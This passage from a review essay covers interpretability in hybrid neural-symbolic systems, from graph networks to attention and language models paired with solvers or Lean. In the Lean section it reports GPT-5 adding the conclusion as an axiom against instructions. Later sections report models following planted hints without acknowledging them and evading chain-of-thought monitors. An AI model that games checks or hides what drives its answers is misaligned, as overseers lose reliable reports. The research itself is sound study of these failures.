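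Without negative weights, a new fact can raise a sum or leave it unchanged but never lower it, and ReLU preserves the order of its inputs, so adding facts to the graph never removes a prediction. This also makes rules easy to check, because if the network predicts a rule's conclusion on the smallest graphs that satisfy its conditions, it will do so on every graph that contains one of them. Earlier work on such *monotonic* graph networks had gone further and found complete sets of rules. As Morris and colleagues recount, these rules can be written in plain Datalog if the network takes the maximum over a node's neighbours, but they also need inequalities, as in DRUM, if it sums over them.

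In a network with several layers, one negative weight may have no effect on the output, because later layers can cancel or reverse its effect. Morris and colleagues therefore looked for a type of neighbour and a path through the layers whose combined effect on an output was negative. Adding enough such neighbours pushes that output below its threshold, whatever else the graph contains. They tried 1,000 random combinations per network and found one for each output of every R-GCN trained in the usual way.

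This standard is strict, because the graph that refutes a rule may need a node with far more neighbours than any real node has. The R-GCN may well follow the planted rules on ordinary graphs, as its accuracy suggests. Morris and colleagues name a more relaxed definition of soundness as future work. Removing negative weights does not guarantee soundness either. On the Freebase version of the same test, the restricted network was again 99.67 per cent accurate, but only 52 per cent of the planted rules were sound for it.

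The restriction also makes some patterns impossible to learn. For example, the rule "if R holds between X and Y, and Y has no S link, then T holds between X and Y" stops applying if a new fact gives Y an S link. Morris and colleagues planted rules with exceptions like this one, along with simple rules, in a graph called WN-hier_nmhier. They also trained intermediate versions, setting small weights to zero until new facts could no longer lower a certain share of the outputs.

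| Training | Accuracy | Simple planted rules that were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% |
| At least one output cannot fall | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than a quarter cannot fall | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than half cannot fall | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.87% | 52% |

The negative weights that ruled out sound rules on the first graph were necessary here to represent the exceptions. Basic Datalog cannot express these exceptions, so the rule language is part of the problem. On three standard benchmarks without planted rules, the restricted networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones, which suggests that exceptions matter less there.

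### "Everything is a publication"

Many graph networks average over neighbours instead of adding them up. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that removing negative weights is not enough for these networks. If a node's only neighbour has some property, the average is 1. Adding nine neighbours without the property lowers the average to 0.1.

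They proved that sound rules can then express very little. In a broad class of rules whose conclusions still hold when facts are added, any sound rule reduces to simpler sound rules that use only a node's own properties and whether it has at least one neighbour of a given kind. A condition on what the neighbours are like adds nothing, because enough other neighbours would dilute its effect. Some of these networks also compute conditions such as "at least half of this person's neighbours are cyclists". Even first-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog, cannot express such conditions, so no complete set of rules exists for those networks in either language.

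One graph, WN-sym, consisted largely of facts that followed from planted rules of the form "if R holds between X and Y, it also holds between Y and X". The averaging network without negative weights was 100 per cent accurate on this graph, but Morris and Horrocks found almost no rules of the simple kind that were sound for that network. All the planted rules were sound for the equivalent network that sums over neighbours instead of averaging.

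The rules they did find were sometimes absurd. On LUBM, a dataset about universities that covers students, professors, courses and publications, the restricted network was 91.5 per cent accurate, compared with 97.1 per cent for the ordinary one. It had also learned that everything is a publication. Networks trained on LUBM had an average of two unconditional rules like this, and those trained on a Freebase benchmark had 29. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so the network has no positive evidence to recognise them by. Without negative weights, it also can't count incoming links as evidence against being a publication, so presumably it could label publications correctly only by labelling everything as one.

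The network also learned the rule that all graduate students are research assistants. It had learned the reverse too, that all research assistants are graduate students, which is sensible. All these rules are sound, meaning that they correctly describe what the network does on any graph. They therefore reveal faults in the network itself, which its test accuracy did not show.

Morris and Horrocks can also give a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule describes the node's whole surroundings and limits the number of neighbours, so that extra neighbours cannot dilute the average. On LUBM, these rules averaged 25 conditions. A simpler rule was also available for all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions. But the simpler rule for predicting that an article is a publication may be that everything is a publication.

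### The dispute over attention in text models

The attention weights in Neural-LP leave out how often a chain matches, so they do not determine the model's answer by themselves. A similar gap led to an earlier dispute about text classifiers. In 2019, these classifiers were often LSTMs, recurrent networks that produced a list of numbers at each position in the text. An attention layer gave every position a weight, and the classifier used the weighted average of these lists to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive. People often coloured the words by weight and took the darkest ones as the reason for the decision.

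Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace criticized this practice in their 2019 paper "Attention is not Explanation". In one test, they compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the effect of leaving the word out, and the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's representation. Those two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. In another test, they kept the trained model fixed and changed its attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that were as different as possible but gave nearly the same output. They found such weights easily and concluded that the original ones could not be a faithful explanation.

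Different attention weights can produce the same verdict while suggesting different reasons for it. Suppose that, before weighting, the numbers at "brilliant" and "moving" each contribute 2 to a positive verdict, and those at "and" contribute 0. Weights of 0.7 on "brilliant", 0.1 on "moving" and 0.2 on "and" give a total of 1.6. Swapping the first two weights gives the same total, but "moving" then appears to be the reason instead of "brilliant".

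Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but not the second. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand are not an alternative explanation of that model. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average review in one of their datasets has 179 words, and many sets of 179 weights lead to the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

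Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models that had to give every word equal weight. On two news datasets, these scored almost as well as models with attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so they dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention explains nothing if the model does not need it. On hospital records of patients who might have diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same model from eight random starts to see how much its attention weights vary by chance. The weights hardly varied for single sentences from film reviews, but they varied so much for patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

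In the most informative test, they used attention weights from one model to guide a simpler one that processes each word separately. They also trained a complete "adversary", a model that makes nearly the same predictions as the original but learns to distribute its attention differently. The scores below are the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
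|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and practically tied for best on anaemia, so they evidently contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on every dataset except anaemia. But weights can help a second model without showing how the first model used them, so the test supports the view that attention is meaningful more than the view that it is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that the adversary could not move its attention as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had.

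Later work has mostly kept these two questions separate. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes a *plausible* explanation, which convinces people, from a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its decision, and an explanation can be either without being the other. The paper also describes a 2019 test by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, who removed words in order of importance and observed how soon the decision changed. Attention combined with its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone.

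*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several ways to make attention more faithful, such as training it to concentrate on fewer words or taking into account the size of the numbers that each weight multiplies. Size matters because a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The paper also reports a more basic objection by Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked why anyone should try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure how much each input affects the output.

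People still use attention weights as explanations, but some now check them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and gives each sentence an attention weight. The paper presents the weights as partial transparency and tests them by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, those sentences mattered, but the test does not show how the model used them.

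The models in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer just before the output. In a transformer, each position already contains information from other positions after the first layer, so a high weight on the position of the word "and" in a late layer may have little to do with that word. The weight shows which positions one head draws information from, but to find out what the head contributes to the answer, researchers have to intervene on the model, as they do when they test circuits.

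## Language models that write out their reasoning or call a solver

The most widely used hybrids today are built on a language model. Some translate a question into logic for a solver to answer, and others write proofs that a separate program checks. Many language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary English before they answer. This text is easy to read, but it may leave out things that affected the answer.

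### From a sentence to a formula

In 2023, Logic-LM and LINC used a language model to translate each problem into formulas and a solver to do the deduction. Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to the language model, which repaired formulas that did not run. LINC produced several translations and took a majority vote over the answers. In both systems, the language model's weights determine the formulas, and the deduction from those formulas is explicit logic.

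Suppose a car's handbook says "the car may drive on only if the light is green", and someone asks whether the car may drive on at a green light. "Only if" states a requirement, and there may be others, such as an empty crossing. The handbook's sentence therefore doesn't settle the question. A language model could easily write the rule the wrong way round:

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
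|---|---|---|
| Rule | If the car may drive on, the light is green | If the light is green, the car may drive on |
| Fact | The light is green | The light is green |
| What the solver derives | Nothing about driving on | The car may drive on |

The language model made the error when it turned "only if" into "if", before the solver ran. The solver works correctly in both columns, but it never receives the English sentence. A person can find the error only by comparing the formula with the handbook.

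Some errors are more trivial. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions translations that use both "like" and "likes", which a solver treats as two unrelated predicates. In an example from *Quizzing the Translation* (2026), GPT-4.1 translated a sentence about how everyone in "Love City" feels about animals but left out the city, so the formula applied to everyone in the world.

### How often the translation fails

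*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these pipelines on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test. In the paper's own method, the language model drafts a plan in English, writes a program from it and repairs the program if it doesn't run. The method can repeat this 20 times. It discards every program that allows no answer or more than one, then takes a majority vote over the rest.

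| System | Language model | Questions with a usable program | Correct among those | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | 32.6% | 60.0% | 19.6% |
| CLOVER | GPT-4o | 59.7% | 78.3% | 46.8% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 1 attempt | GPT-4 | 43.3% | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 20 attempts | GPT-4 | 91.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% |

Repeated attempts nearly always produced a usable program, but about one in seven of the resulting answers was still wrong. Ni and colleagues found annotation errors in the test, which may account for some of these. Discarding programs greatly improved accuracy, which was only 45.1 per cent with 20 attempts and no discarding. However, this step depends on knowing that exactly one option is correct, which an exam guarantees but a customer's question usually does not.

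The method has also been tested with models newer than GPT-4. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83.0 per cent with written reasoning alone to 93.8 per cent. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7 per cent with written reasoning alone, and using the solver did not improve that score.

Whether a solver helps also depends on the task. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on Zebra puzzles, where a list of clues determines which person, pet and colour belong to each house. A solver raised accuracy from 28.2 to 71.7 per cent, because it can try an arrangement, find a conflict and go back. On EntailmentBank, where the model derives conclusions from facts stated in natural language, accuracy fell from 81.8 to 27.4 per cent. Those problems rely on unstated knowledge, which a language model can use when it reasons in English but often fails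 to write into the program. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train language models to call a solver several times per problem, and report substantial gains on logic tasks.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured how often three small open models translate single sentences correctly, which final-answer scores don't show. Between 66 and 74 per cent of the translations matched the reference on three standard benchmarks, but only 23 per cent did on a set of longer sentences designed to be difficult. *Quizzing the Translation* reports a lower error rate for three translators, including GPT-4.1, with confirmed errors in 29 of 434 translations (6.7 per cent). At that rate, if errors were independent, a translator would get every sentence in a ten-sentence problem right only about half the time.

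### The expected verdict from the wrong formula

A wrong translation can still give the expected answer, which makes it harder to notice. Suppose an engineer uses a solver to check whether a set of driving rules is consistent, and the language model translates "keep the speed below 50" as "speed > 50". Each version allows at least one speed, so the solver returns "satisfiable" either way.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, 2026) assembled 950 translations by language models and found that 260 (27 per cent) ran and gave the expected verdict but were not logically equivalent to the reference. The share may be different for translations outside their benchmark. They also trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to judge whether a formula fits the original text. Given a random faithful translation and a random unfaithful one, it scores the faithful one higher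 about 96 per cent of the time. This makes it a useful filter, but the judgement about meaning is then held in another model's weights.

Clark and Katz use explicit rules to check a language model's translations of English sentences into logic. Their program parses each sentence with a hand-written grammar and lists the logical readings that the grammar allows. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the search is incomplete, the program gives no verdict. On the ProofWriter benchmark, a symbolic reasoner that used the first translation that ran was right on 85.2 per cent of the questions it answered. When every sentence had to pass the grammar check, all its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5 per cent of the questions, because one unconfirmed sentence blocks the whole problem.

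The grammar can't determine what a speaker meant, either. "Every student read a book" may refer to one book or many, and the program accepts both readings. It also accepts "no car is red" as a reading of "some car is not red", which few speakers would intend. Each benchmark also needed its own conversion rules, which Clark and Katz wrote with help from a language model.

### Proofs that Lean checks

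Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose core, the kernel, checks every step of a formal proof. Marra and colleagues count Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and agents that combine language models with Lean among the prominent recent hybrids. In these systems, the network proposes a proof and Lean accepts or rejects it.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, include a small example in their instructions to models. Axiom T1 is that the cat is blue, and axiom R1 is that everything blue is nice. The proof that the cat is nice is `R1 Cat T1`, which applies the rule to the cat and supplies T1 as evidence that it is blue. If a network proposed only `R1 Cat`, Lean would reject it because the evidence is missing.

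With two axioms, there is almost nothing else to try. In a serious proof, thousands of known theorems might apply at a given point, and the network's weights largely determine which ones the system tries first. The finished proof doesn't record why the network preferred them, but its validity doesn't depend on those reasons. A poor choice wastes computing time, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof unless the kernel has a bug. The driving system has no such check, because its stopping rule must use whatever value the network gives for "pedestrian".

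Lean guarantees only that the formal theorem follows from the formal axioms. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviews 145 rejected outputs from seven systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, and identifies 132 as translation errors. Some of the faulty statements were true whatever their terms meant, and others had assumptions that made the theorem vacuous.

Kim and colleagues tested whether models exploit this gap. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to formalise and prove in Lean. When a model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, they found no systematic cheating. Models that could not prove the assigned answer usually reported failure.

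The researchers then divided the work into two stages and told the models not to change the axioms in the second. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A correct proof needs a rule that connects results in a place with results at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, found no proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial.

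Lean accepted both proofs. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's extra axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's error, which was there from the start. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge did not detect that error either. DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer, so a test that scored only answers would have counted this as a success.

### Planted hints and written reasoning

Users of a language model may see a *chain of thought*, the text that the model writes before its answer, but most receive no formula or proof. The model generates each word using the words before it, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. But the question also influences the answer directly, so the chain of thought may omit parts of the question that affected the answer.

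To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent.

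Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and a rate of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the test with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It counts the results in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords first, so a mention of the hint was enough to count, and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

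| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords first, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models on one count and seventh on the other. Across all models, the two counts give rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), recommends reporting such a range instead of a single figure. DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement.

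Whether people see the hint mentioned also depends on which text they can read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

A missing mention is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a larger computing budget raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also showed that an unmentioned hint can change what the model writes, and through that its answer.

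### Text that the model needs

The hints in these experiments are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), the evaluation organisation METR argued that a model's text is far more informative when the model needs it to do the task. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out their working, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor acknowledged the clue.

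This standard is more lenient than the one Chen and colleagues used. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then works out 23. It passes because it showed the steps, even though it gave a false source for them. METR replies that such a text still reveals that the model used the clue. A second model, which saw the text but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of genuine solutions. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have made the models mention the clues more often.

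In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested the same idea on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. Their simple hint was a wrong answer placed in a tag beside the question. The complex hint was a calculation such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

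All eleven models chose the hinted option more often with the simple hint than without it, and they often didn't mention the hint. Dhoot and colleagues took the share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it and subtracted the share that chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, but its complex hint was a different kind of puzzle.

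The experiment can't separate two possible explanations for the drop. Decoding the hint may force a model to write out the steps, or the model may be less inclined to follow a hint that takes work. Models also differ in which tasks they need to work through in writing. Most needed to do so to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. The protection may therefore cover fewer tasks as models improve.

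So far, models often write out their working even when they don't need to. In tests with five kinds of complex hint, each model followed each kind without showing its working at most 30 per cent of the time. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop writing out their working if developers train them against a monitor.

An agent gets much of its information from tools, and its written reasoning is less reliable when it uses that information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views, placing the same cue either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

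Every model recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

### Checkpoints inside an agent

An auditor who reads a chain of thought can reject a bad step but can't trace it to the computation that produced it. In the position paper *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes an agent design in which the model passes through several symbolic checkpoints before producing its output. Each checkpoint would hold a value that people can understand without a separate interpretation tool. Later steps would have to use that value, so changing it would change the rest of the computation.

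Yang's example is an agent that handles a refund request, with the refund amount as one checkpoint. Suppose the agent arrives at £500 for a £50 purchase. An auditor could replace 500 with 50 before any money moved, and the later steps would use the new figure. An ordinary rule that blocks excessive payments could also catch this error. More checkpoints, perhaps for the order and the refund policy the agent used, could help show where the 500 came from.

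Yang describes three obstacles. Nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, although the Cyc project began trying to build one in the 1980s. Existing systems that closely combine networks and symbols usually follow a fixed procedure for one kind of task. Designers also have to decide which knowledge to put into rules, which suit the syntax of a programming language better than matters of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms.

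The paper reports no experiments, so we don't know whether a general-purpose language model built this way would work well. A network would still fill in each checkpoint, and the number labelled "refund amount" could represent something else, as happens with mislabelled concepts in other hybrids.
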